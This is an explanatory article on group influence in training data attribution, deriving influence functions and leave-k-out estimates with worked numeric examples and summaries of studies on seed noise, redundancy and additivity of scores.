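# Group influence: explaining a model by the effect of removing many training examples together

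## Training examples, influence, and explanations of a whole model

Group influence is an estimate of how a trained machine-learning model would change if a group of its training examples had been left out. It is a form of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers use such methods to find mislabelled data, to divide credit among the people or sources that supplied the data, and to explain why a model behaves as it does. The formula for group influence builds on that of an older estimate, which scores one training example at a time.

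### Parameters, loss and curvature

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its parameters, and θ stands for the whole list of them. A simple model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital might have one parameter for each recorded fact about the patient (age, length of stay and so on); a large language model has billions. Training means choosing θ so that the model fits n known examples z₁, …, zₙ, each usually an input paired with the right answer. For every example a loss ℓ(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly the model does on it. The training loss is the sum:

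L(θ) = ℓ(z₁, θ) + ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)

The goal of training is to find θ̂, the parameters that minimize L. Many training recipes add a penalty on large parameters, and L includes any such penalty.

The gradient of one example's loss, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), lists the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum of L, the gradients generally differ from example to example, but together with the gradient of the penalty, if there is one, they add up to zero.

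The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂, with a row and a column for each parameter. It measures curvature, meaning how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂ in a given direction. The higher the curvature, the more a move of a given size raises the loss, and the more tightly the data constrain the parameters in that direction.

### Leaving one example out

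Suppose that example zⱼ had never been in the training set. Training on the other n − 1 examples would give slightly different parameters, θ̂₋ⱼ. To express the difference as a single number one needs a target function f, which is whatever quantity calls for an explanation: the loss on one test case, an average over many, or a measure of some behaviour. The leave-one-out effect of zⱼ is then

f(θ̂₋ⱼ) − f(θ̂)

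*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the leave-one-out effect as both the simplest and the oldest measure of influence. It works for any kind of model, since it requires only the ability to train the model. But computing the effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full data and one with each example left out. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, has 392,702 training examples in the version used in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019), so computing all the leave-one-out effects would take 392,703 trainings.

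Modern training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different predictions, and this noise may hide the effect of removing one example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, and doing so for all n training examples takes n times as many.

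### The influence function

An influence function avoids the retraining by putting a derivative in place of the removal. An example in the training set has weight 1 in the sum L, and a missing example has weight 0. Let the weight of zⱼ be 1 − t, and let t run from 0 to 1. For each t, training would arrive at the parameters θ(t) that minimise

L(θ) − t ℓ(zⱼ, θ)

so that θ(0) is θ̂ and θ(1) is θ̂₋ⱼ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and hence for every t

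∇L(θ(t)) − t ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ(t)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to t and set t = 0. The first term gives Hθ′(0). The second gives −gⱼ, plus a piece that still carries the factor t and therefore vanishes. What remains is Hθ′(0) = gⱼ, or

θ′(0) = H⁻¹gⱼ

This is the velocity at which the parameters start to move as weight drains out of the example. The approximation lies in the next step, which supposes that they keep this velocity all the way to t = 1, so that θ̂₋ⱼ − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹gⱼ. The chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a change in the target function:

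f(θ̂₋ⱼ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

The right-hand side is the influence of zⱼ on f. (The superscript T marks a product of two lists, entry by entry, added up.)

The influence function can be checked by hand on a model with one parameter, θ, that summarises the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, so the best θ is the mean, 4. Each loss has second derivative 1, so their sum, H, is 5. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 10 will shift θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual shift is −1.5. The prediction has the right sign but is a fifth too small. With n numbers, the prediction is (n − 1)/n of the actual shift, so the relative error shrinks as n grows.

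In the formula, an example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so it tends to have little influence. The inverse Hessian enlarges the effect in directions of low curvature, where changing the parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The gradient of f picks out the part of the parameter change that affects f.

Influence estimates that leave out the Hessian can be badly misleading. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows this with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, the gradients alone make every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 look harmful. When the Hessian is included, many of the harmful images are 7s drawn so differently from the test image that they make the right answer less likely.

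With p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang avoided computing the inverse. They solved for the vector s = H⁻¹∇f(θ̂) using only products of the Hessian with a vector, and for one example such a product takes about as much computation as the gradient. The score of any training example is then the dot product of s with gⱼ, so s needs to be computed only once per target function for all n examples.

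### What the formula assumes, and which way the sign runs

The derivation requires a loss that is smooth enough to differentiate twice. L must also be strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and have positive curvature at that point. Together, these conditions guarantee that H has an inverse and that θ(t) is well defined. Finally, training must have reached the lowest point, because otherwise the gradient is not zero and the equation that starts the derivation is false.

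Logistic regression, a standard linear classification method, meets these conditions when it includes a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang tested the formula on such a model, which had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images of digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained the model, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones. Neural networks usually don't meet the conditions, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the standard fixes make the score estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

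Below, a score is always the predicted change in f when the data are removed. If f is a loss, a positive score means the loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping, and a negative score means it was hurting. If f is the probability of the right answer, the signs mean the opposite.

Published formulas differ in sign and scale, so their scores must be converted before they can be compared. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight, which introduces a minus sign, and they average the training loss instead of summing it, so their score must be multiplied by −1/n to match the formula above. Koh and colleagues use the summed loss and the effect of removal, as here, and remark that statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight. Sindlinger and colleagues use the removal sign with the averaged loss, so their basic formula gives n times the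 predicted change. They then rescale the gradients to unit length, after which the scores can be used to compare examples but no longer predict how much f will change.

### From outliers to machine learning

The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers made little use of it before 2017. Statisticians already had the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with each observation omitted in turn to judge how variable the estimate is. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, proposed giving the observation slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero. One of its worked examples, an estimate with a single parameter, gives the one-parameter version of the formula above, with the sign for added weight. The result is an observation's own term divided by the sum of all the observations'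 slopes. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to learn how robust the estimator is to small disturbances in the data.

Neither was trying to explain a particular fitted model. That aim is closer to the surface in work on linear regression, where, as Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned, a fit may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall pattern. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the coefficients move when one data point is deleted. This seems to call for n + 1 regressions, but Cook gave a closed form that needs only one. It works out to the influence-function prediction divided by 1 − vᵢ, where vᵢ grows as the inputs of point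 i stand further apart from the rest. (In the example of the five numbers each vᵢ is 1/5, and −1.2 divided by 0.8 is the true shift of −1.5.)

Cook also applied the measure to American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual after adjustment for its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients furthest, to the edge of a 35% confidence region. The points that fit worst are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the coefficients.

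The data sets in this early literature were tiny; Koh and Liang mention one with 24 observations and 10 parameters. They made the calculation feasible for modern models and used it to explain predictions. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method's present use in machine learning to their paper. It lists data valuation, fairness and machine unlearning (removing the effect of chosen data from a trained model) among recent applications.

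### What kind of explanation this is

Training data are only one place to look for an explanation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data, and to internal components of the model such as neurons or layers. All three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, but they give different kinds of explanation.

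Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission from records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each. The data contained 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model did not reveal the cause, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child, but influence scores did reveal it. For one misclassified test child, picked at random, the scores of the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as those of the next most influential patients. Removing the one who had not been readmitted would have raised the loss on the test child, and removing any of the other three would have lowered it.

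Such scores can also show differences between models that make the same prediction. In the same paper, two image classifiers correctly labelled a test picture as a fish. One classifier compared images pixel by pixel, and its helpful training pictures were mostly fish that resembled the test picture. The other was a neural network with only its top layer retrained, and some of its most helpful training pictures were of dogs.

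All of these are local explanations, because each accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. Fouilhé's research internship report, *Influence functions for global explainability of deep neural networks* (2023), links the type of explanation to who wants it. A mortgage applicant turned down by a lender's model wants a local explanation, while developers, regulators and scientists more often want a global one.

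The influence function helps with the second, because f can be the average loss over a whole test set. An example's influence on that average is the average of its influences on the individual test cases. But this still gives only one number for each training example, and a ranking of 20,000 patients doesn't explain what the model learned from the older patients, or from those of one hospital. Because the formula depends on the model not changing too much, Koh and Liang left the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients as an open question at the end of their paper.

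## Why one example's influence says little about a model

A group of training examples can shape a model even when the influence of each one is close to zero. One example among n carries 1/n of the weight in training, so the effect of removing it usually shrinks as n grows. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can change the outputs by more than removing the example does. A model also learns most of its behaviour from many overlapping examples, so when one is missing, it still learns the same thing from the rest. More computing can make small effects measurable despite the noise, but it can't correct for this overlap.

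### The weight of one example

The Hessian H in the formula H⁻¹gⱼ is a sum over all n examples, so it grows roughly in proportion to n, while gⱼ comes from a single example and does not. An example therefore has about a tenth of the influence when there is ten times as much data of the same kind.

In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024), Covert, Ji and colleagues retrained models to measure how a data point's contribution changes with the size of the training set. They defined the contribution as the drop in loss on new data when the point is added to a random training set of size k, which equals the rise in loss if the point is then removed. For each of 1,000 film reviews, they averaged this over 1,000 random sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000. The averages closely followed the curve c/k^α, where c and α differ from review to review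 and α was often between 1 and 1.5. Making the training set ten times larger reduces a point's average contribution to 10% of its former value if α is 1, and to about 3% if α is 1.5. The curve fitted well for three data sets and three kinds of model, all of them small. It describes only averages, and the same point often lowered the loss when added to one training set and raised it when added to another of the same size.

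Individual examples can differ from the average, and in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for such exceptions in image classifiers. They defined a model's memorization of a training image as the drop in its chance of labelling that image correctly when the image is left out of training. To avoid retraining separately for every image, they trained models on random subsets, each containing 70% of the images. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes. Each image was missing from about 30% of the subsets, so they could use the same models to estimate memorization for every image, by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it.

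About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3, meaning that leaving such an image out of training lowers the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raises the chance of labelling a test image of the same class correctly by at least 15 points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in such pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and those 888 images accounted for 2.38 of them.

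A rare example can matter a lot, but only to a few test cases. If one training image changes accuracy on one test image by 40 points, it changes the average over 50,000 test images by less than a thousandth of a point. Many of the strongest pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the data. Where the influence exceeded 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. Training on subsets can also inflate the number of strong pairs. If a training image has one near-copy, removing the image from the full data changes little, but 30% of the random subsets lack the copy, and in those subsets the image does matter.

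### Seed noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the leave-one-out effect with the noise of training. Their tiny training sets held either 150 images of three handwritten digits or 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. They trained small networks with and without each training image, from ten random starting points, and kept the last five saved states of each run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the effect differed reliably from zero by computing a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if removing the training image had no effect. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05.

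The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When all runs shared one starting point and differed only in how they grouped the examples into batches, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting point contributed more of the noise. Larger models had higher p-values. With a vision transformer, the average for the digits was 0.786 even from a fixed starting point.

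These averages are better for comparing settings than for measuring the noise in any one of them. An exact test would average 0.5 if no image had any effect, so the figure of 0.692 cannot be precise. But noise still hid most of the effects, even though an example in a training set of 500 carries far more weight than one in a data set of practical size. A minority of pairs showed consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those. They also found that, for the digits, average influence-function scores did not correlate with the average measured effects.

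Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as one random draw from a distribution of possible models, and argue that attribution should measure how removing an example changes that distribution. They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, using unrolled differentiation, which takes derivatives through the steps of training, to predict the effects of removing single examples. In individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. When the effects were averaged over runs with different seeds, the correlation approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The basis for extending the conclusion to influence functions is their proof that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation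 converges to the influence function after long enough training, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat.

The effects in this experiment were real but tiny, and measuring such effects takes many training runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is ten times the effect, it takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the effect to reach twice its standard error. If the effect shrinks to a tenth because the data set is ten times larger, and the seed noise stays the same, it takes about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, reports a check of this kind on a language model. The training set held only 1,024 passages, and testing 50 of them took 2,550 training runs.

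An example can affect a model even if its average effect across training runs is near zero. In an artificial regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

### A rule with a thousand teachers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training set contains 1,000 near-copies of a rule. The model ignores the rule at θ = 0 and follows it completely at θ = 1. Each copy adds a loss of half the squared distance between θ and 1, and a penalty of 5θ² pulls θ towards 0. With m copies, the total of the losses and the penalty is lowest at θ = m/(m + 10).

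| Copies removed | θ after retraining | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | – |
| 1 | 0.990 | −0.0000098 |
| 500 | 0.980 | −0.0097 |
| 900 | 0.909 | −0.081 |
| 990 | 0.500 | −0.490 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.990 |

The model loses the rule when all 1,000 copies are removed, even though removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The 1,000 leave-one-out effects add up to −0.0098, about 1% of the effect of removing all the copies together. If the data had contained only one copy, removing it would have changed θ by −0.091, over nine thousand times as much as removing one of the 1,000.

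Philosophers call this overdetermination. An outcome has more causes than it needs, so it would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. The usual example is a firing squad in which each bullet alone would have killed the prisoner. The prisoner would have died even if one soldier had not fired, so by that test no soldier caused the death. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes a similar point about training data. An example carries some information of its own and some that it shares with other examples, and leaving it out removes only the information that it doesn't share.

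The score is small because the gradient is small and the curvature is large. The other copies have already brought θ close to 1, so this copy's gradient is only −0.0099. They also raise the curvature to 1,010, so removing one copy moves θ less. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives an influence of −0.0000098, which matches the true leave-one-out effect to two significant figures. Nothing in this model is random, so seed noise does not affect the result.

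An effect too small to measure is therefore a different problem from a measurable effect that reveals little about the model as a whole. In the concrete experiment, hundreds of extra runs made the effects distinguishable from noise. For the thousand copies, extra runs would only confirm that the model doesn't need any particular copy, without showing where the rule came from.

The same difficulty arises in real language models, though it can be partly fixed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. They varied the number N of differently worded documents per fact and measured what share of a fact's N documents appeared among the N highest-scoring documents. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share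 fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian.

Part of the explanation is that the gradient shrinks, as in the one-parameter model. With the usual loss, the gradient for each token (a word or piece of a word) carries a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to that token, so it vanishes where the model has learned the text well. But Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to averaging, because a document's score averages over all its tokens and only a few of them carry the fact. They removed the factor 1 − p and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that a plain comparison of gradients recovered from 0.01 to 1.00. So redundancy doesn't always hide the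 responsible documents. However, the test measures only their ranking, and a correct ranking doesn't show how much the model would change without them.

Training examples can overlap in what a model learns from them without being copies. Sindlinger and colleagues review experiments in which researchers filter a whole grammatical pattern out of the training text. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases built like "a beautiful five days", and their models still generalized to the construction because related ones remained. By contrast, Oba and colleagues' models learned invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. How much examples overlap therefore seems to depend on what the model is learning.

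Influence scores can be concentrated in a few examples even when many share responsibility for a model's behavior, so the results of *STRIDE* (2026) need not contradict the premise that one example's influence reveals little about a model. *STRIDE* finds that a small fraction of the training examples holds most of the influence in the data sets it covers. But if a thousand copies each score close to zero, other examples will account for most of the total, however large the copies' joint effect is. *STRIDE* also assumes that influences add up, and in the one-parameter model that assumption misses 99% of the joint effect.

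### What a list of top scores contains

Explanations that list the training examples with the highest individual scores tend to contain outliers, because an example that the model fits badly has a large gradient and can influence many outputs at once. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods on a classifier of dogs and fish. The training images that appeared most often in explanations usually had a high loss, and many were hard even for a person to classify. With influence functions and ten examples per explanation, an average of 16% of the images in the lists for two random test images appeared in both lists.

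Filtering out such examples can remove relevant ones. Nematov and colleagues also planted rules in a set of text messages, such as one that made every message in French spam, and measured what share of the examples in an explanation fell under the relevant rule. With ten examples per explanation, the share was 82% for influence functions but 30% for a variant that penalizes high-loss examples. Some of the outliers were messages that had taught the rule or broken it.

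Another reason repeats appear together among the top scorers is that a few near-copies that the model still fits imperfectly have similar gradients, and therefore similar scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that picking the top scorers one by one ignores interactions between examples and over-counts near-duplicates.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, examined both problems in three small language models. For each of 1,000 test cases, they selected ten training examples from about 86,600 and measured how well a weighted average of the ten gradients reproduced the gradient of the test case. A score of zero decibels is no better than using no examples, and negative scores are worse. The ten examples ranked most influential by either of two gradient-based estimates scored between −22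 and −23, while ten random examples scored −2.57. Choosing from the top 100 for variety as well as influence improved the score by only two or three decibels, so repetition among the examples accounts for a small part of the deficit.

The gap between top-ranked and random examples probably overstates how poor the top-ranked ones are. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so examples with large gradients overshoot the target. The ten least influential examples scored −0.14, better than random. Schoenegger and Roth defend this result by arguing that removing such examples is least likely to change the model's output, but ten tiny gradients would produce the same score while explaining nothing. A simple search for shared words scored far better, about +22, so the data did contain relevant examples. Schoenegger and Roth leave open whether inaccurate influence estimates are part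 of the cause.

Even a list free of outliers and repeats would not be a global explanation. An unusual example whose removal lowered θ by 0.001 would rank above all of the thousand copies, each with a score about a hundred times smaller, although together the copies account for the whole rule. Revealing their role requires removing nearly all of them together, since θ is still 0.909 with 900 of the 1,000 gone.

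## Removing a group: the exact effect and its first-order estimate

For a group S of k training examples, let θ̂₋S be the parameters that result from training on the other n − k. The leave-k-out effect of S on a target function f is

f(θ̂₋S) − f(θ̂)

When k = 1, this is the leave-one-out effect. Any subset of the training data can be a group, but the examples in interesting groups usually have something in common. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image-generation models, groups the training data by class or artistic style and estimates how the model would behave if it had been trained without one of these groups.

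Here θ̂₋S minimizes the training loss L minus the losses of the group's members, so any penalty on large parameters stays the same while the number of examples falls. Training on the average loss plus a fixed penalty gives a different answer. In the earlier example of a rule with a thousand copies, removing 999 of them lowers θ from 0.990 to 0.091 if the penalty is fixed relative to the sum of the losses, but doesn't change θ if it is fixed relative to their average.

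### What the definition leaves open

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an effect has a definite value only once we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a model. In a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, they computed the effects of single examples exactly and found that removing an example and giving it extra weight generally produce different rankings. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree and both be accurate if they estimate different quantities.

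Experimenters who remove training data must choose whether to replace it. *Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how language models learn facts, describes "removing" relevant documents, but its experiments replace them with others. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, also used replacement. They trained 32 language models of 124 million parameters and, in 24 of them, swapped one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch for a row containing a chosen passage. Each altered run had an unaltered twin with the same seed, data order and number of steps, and the two were identical until the swap at step 200 of 9,536. Because the whole row differed between twins, comparing them could not isolate the passage's effect. To measure what the models had learned from the passage, Speck and Shepard compared runs given different passages in the same surrounding text.

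Fifty steps after the swap, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable in the experiment. The effect of removing a text may therefore depend on when in training the model sees it, and on the choice of f. The final parameters of twins were 44.1% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds, but the loss rose only 3.0% as much along the straight line between twins as it did between runs with different seeds.

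The experimenter must also choose the number of training steps. If every run passes through its data three times, a run with a quarter of the examples removed makes a quarter fewer updates, so its results combine the effect of removing the group with the effect of shorter training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) keeps the batches and the number of steps fixed and gives the removed examples a weight of zero. The retraining check in *LoRIF* likewise uses the same starting point, data order and batches for the runs with and without an example.

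The definition also doesn't specify whether f(θ̂₋S) refers to one training run or to an average over many. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that without a fixed seed, attribution can predict only how a new model would behave on average. The expected squared error of any prediction is then its squared distance from the average outcome plus the variance between runs, which no attribution method can reduce. Fixing the initialization and data order removes this variance, so attribution can address how this particular model would have turned out. Averaging the effects for individual models over many seeds gives the effect on the average model.

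Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing data can also change how much f varies between runs, so the average is not the only option. Researchers often average over a few runs. One test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) removes a separate group for each of 100 test cases and retrains with three seeds, so each group size requires 300 training runs.

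People who download a finished model often can't retrain it. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the finished model further, once on all the data and once with an example left out, and averaging the difference over random orderings. The run on all the data is needed because most neural networks have not fully converged and would change with further training anyway. The result measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which can differ from what the example contributed during the original training.

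Most of these choices make no difference if the model's loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. The seed and the order of the data then don't affect the result, and deleting an example is the same as giving it zero weight. The derivation of group influence assumes such a model.

### Deriving group influence

The steps are the same as for one example, except that the weight of every member of S falls together. Let θ(t) be the parameters that training reaches when each member has weight 1 − t. The gradient of the weighted loss is zero there, so for every t

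∇L(θ(t)) − t Σ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ(t)) = 0

where the sum runs over the members of S. Differentiating with respect to t gives

[H(t) − t H_S(t)] θ′(t) = Σ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ(t))

where H(t) is the Hessian of L at θ(t), and H_S(t) is the Hessian of the group's own losses at the same point. The bracket is the curvature that remains when the group has lost a fraction t of its weight. At t = 0 it is simply H, the Hessian at the trained parameters, and the right-hand side is the sum of the members' gradients gⱼ. Therefore

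θ′(0) = H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ

If the parameters keep this velocity until t = 1, the chain rule gives

f(θ̂₋S) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ

The right-hand side is S's group influence. Koh and colleagues use the formula in this form. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss, so its formula includes a factor of 1/n.

The formula makes two linear approximations. It assumes that the parameters move at constant velocity as the group loses weight, although the bracket above shows that the curvature changes. It also assumes that f changes at a constant rate as the parameters move. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and both are more reliable for small shifts than for large ones.

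### Why the scores add up

The group influence of S is the sum of its members' individual influences, ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ, a property called additivity. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) explains that additivity holds because the same inverse-curvature matrix, H⁻¹, acts on every member's gradient. This matrix comes from the full training set, so the formula scores each example as if the rest of the group were still there.

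The first-order estimate is additive, so a group's score is the sum of its members' individual scores. A single vector, s = H⁻¹∇f(θ̂), gives all n individual scores for a target function. A training set of 100 examples has about 2.4 × 10²³ groups of 25, and any of them can be scored by adding 25 of the same 100 numbers. The group of a given size with the highest predicted effect consists of the examples with the highest individual scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that these scores can be reused for groups of any size.

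Additivity comes from the approximation, and the true effects are generally not additive, as Heo and colleagues stress. Methods that compare numerical representations of texts, rather than gradients, usually sum scores over a group too. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both gradient-based and representation-based methods for assuming additivity. A sum also discards information about the members. Choi and colleagues point out that a total near zero can mean either that no member has much influence or that large influences cancel.

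The sum stops working when f is the loss on the removed group itself. This target, which Koh and colleagues call self-loss, measures how much worse the model does on the group's examples after training without them. Its gradient is Σ gⱼ, so the predicted effect is

(Σ gⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (Σ gⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives a term for each member and each pair of members. Suppose that a single example has a predicted self-loss effect of a. If the group consists of that example and an exact copy, the sum of the gradients doubles and the prediction becomes 4a, while the two separate predictions add up to only 2a. They differ because f changes from group to group, so the vector s must be recalculated for each one. If f is instead the loss on a fixed set of training examples, the scores add up, even for groups chosen from that set.

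### A mean of one hundred numbers

The model used above to estimate the mean of five numbers also allows an exact check of group predictions. With 100 numbers and the same squared loss, the Hessian is 100. The gradient for a number 4 above the mean is −4, so the predicted effect of removing it is −4/100 = −0.04. The other 99 numbers lie below the old mean by 4 in total, so the exact shift is −4/99 ≈ −0.0404, and the estimate is 1% too small.

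If we now remove 25 numbers that average 4 above the mean, their gradients add up to −100, and the predicted shift is −100/100 = −1.0. But the deviations of the remaining 75 numbers from the original mean also add up to −100, so the exact shift is −100/75 ≈ −1.333, and the estimate misses a quarter of it.

For any group of k out of n numbers that average d above the mean, the predicted shift is −kd/n and the exact shift is −kd/(n − k). The exact effect is therefore n/(n − k) times the predicted effect. This ratio depends only on the fraction removed:

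| Numbers removed (of 100, averaging 4 above the mean) | Predicted shift | Exact shift | Exact ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.0404 | 1.01 |
| 10 | −0.40 | −0.444 | 1.11 |
| 25 | −1.00 | −1.333 | 1.33 |
| 50 | −2.00 | −4.000 | 2.00 |
| 90 | −3.60 | −36.000 | 10.00 |

Because the ratio does not depend on d, the estimate ranks groups of equal size correctly here, but it can misrank groups of different sizes. Removing ten numbers that average 6 above the mean has a predicted effect of −0.6 and an exact effect of −0.667. Removing fifty that average 1.1 above it has a predicted effect of −0.55 and an exact effect of −1.1. Removing the group of fifty therefore moves the mean further, although its predicted effect is smaller.

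The estimate falls short because the curvature changes as the group is removed. The curvature is 100 when the 25 numbers have full weight and 75 when they have none. The mean's velocity is −1.0 per unit of t at the start and −1.778 at t = 1, but group influence uses only the starting value. The same applies to the thousand copies of a rule. The copies and the penalty together give a curvature of 1,010, and the penalty alone gives 10, so the exact effect is 101 times the predicted one. A group that supplies most of the curvature can therefore cause a much larger error than its share of the data suggests.

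With many parameters and a quadratic loss, the exact shift is (H − H_S)⁻¹ Σ gⱼ. If the group supplies the fraction k/n of the curvature in every direction, this is again n/(n − k) times the first-order estimate. For other losses, the same expression, with both Hessians taken at θ̂, gives the Newton step estimate. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) notes that this estimate is exact for quadratic losses. People rarely use it at scale because each new group requires another matrix inversion and, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* points out, the estimate is not additive. Rubinstein and Hopkins use the factor n/(n − k) in a correction that needs less computation and stays additive for groups of a given size.

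In this example, group influence also gives the exact effect of replacing the 25 numbers with copies of the old mean. There are still 100 numbers, so the curvature stays at 100 and the mean shifts by exactly −1.0, as predicted. *Integrated Influence* proves a related result for squared loss, that the influence function corresponds to replacing an example's target value with the model's own prediction, which keeps the example in the data but removes its pull on the parameters. Replacing the 25 numbers with random draws from the other 75 would instead shift the mean by −1.333 on average, the same as deleting them.

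So far f has been θ itself, which is linear in θ. If f is instead the loss on a test number equal to the old mean, its gradient is zero, and so is the influence of every group. But removing the 25 numbers moves θ by −1.333 and raises the loss on the test number from 0 to 0.889. Correcting this error requires a second-order term for f, even if the change in the parameters is predicted perfectly.

### Adding data, cross-validation and Shapley values

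The effect of adding data can differ in size from the leave-k-out effect. Putting the 25 numbers back with the other 75 raises the mean by 1.333, because it restores the original data. But adding 25 new numbers with the same average to the full 100 raises the mean by only 100/125 = 0.8. Heo and colleagues show that the first-order predictions for adding and removing a group differ only in sign, so the formula predicts +1.0 for the addition and −1.0 for the removal. Here it overestimates the size of the effect of adding numbers and underestimates that of removing them.

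Cross-validation also trains models with groups left out, but it does so to estimate how well a training method predicts new data. It tests each model on the group left out of its training and averages the results over many groups. The leave-k-out effect uses the same f for every group, so that groups can be compared, and keeps their results separate. According to Koh and colleagues, the average of the exact self-loss effect over all groups of size k equals the leave-k-out cross-validation loss minus the training loss. Models from an ordinary cross-validation can also yield leave-k-out effects if one evaluates the same f on all of them and compares them with the full model. But the groups are usually random, so they are of little use for explaining what a model learned from one hospital or one kind of text.

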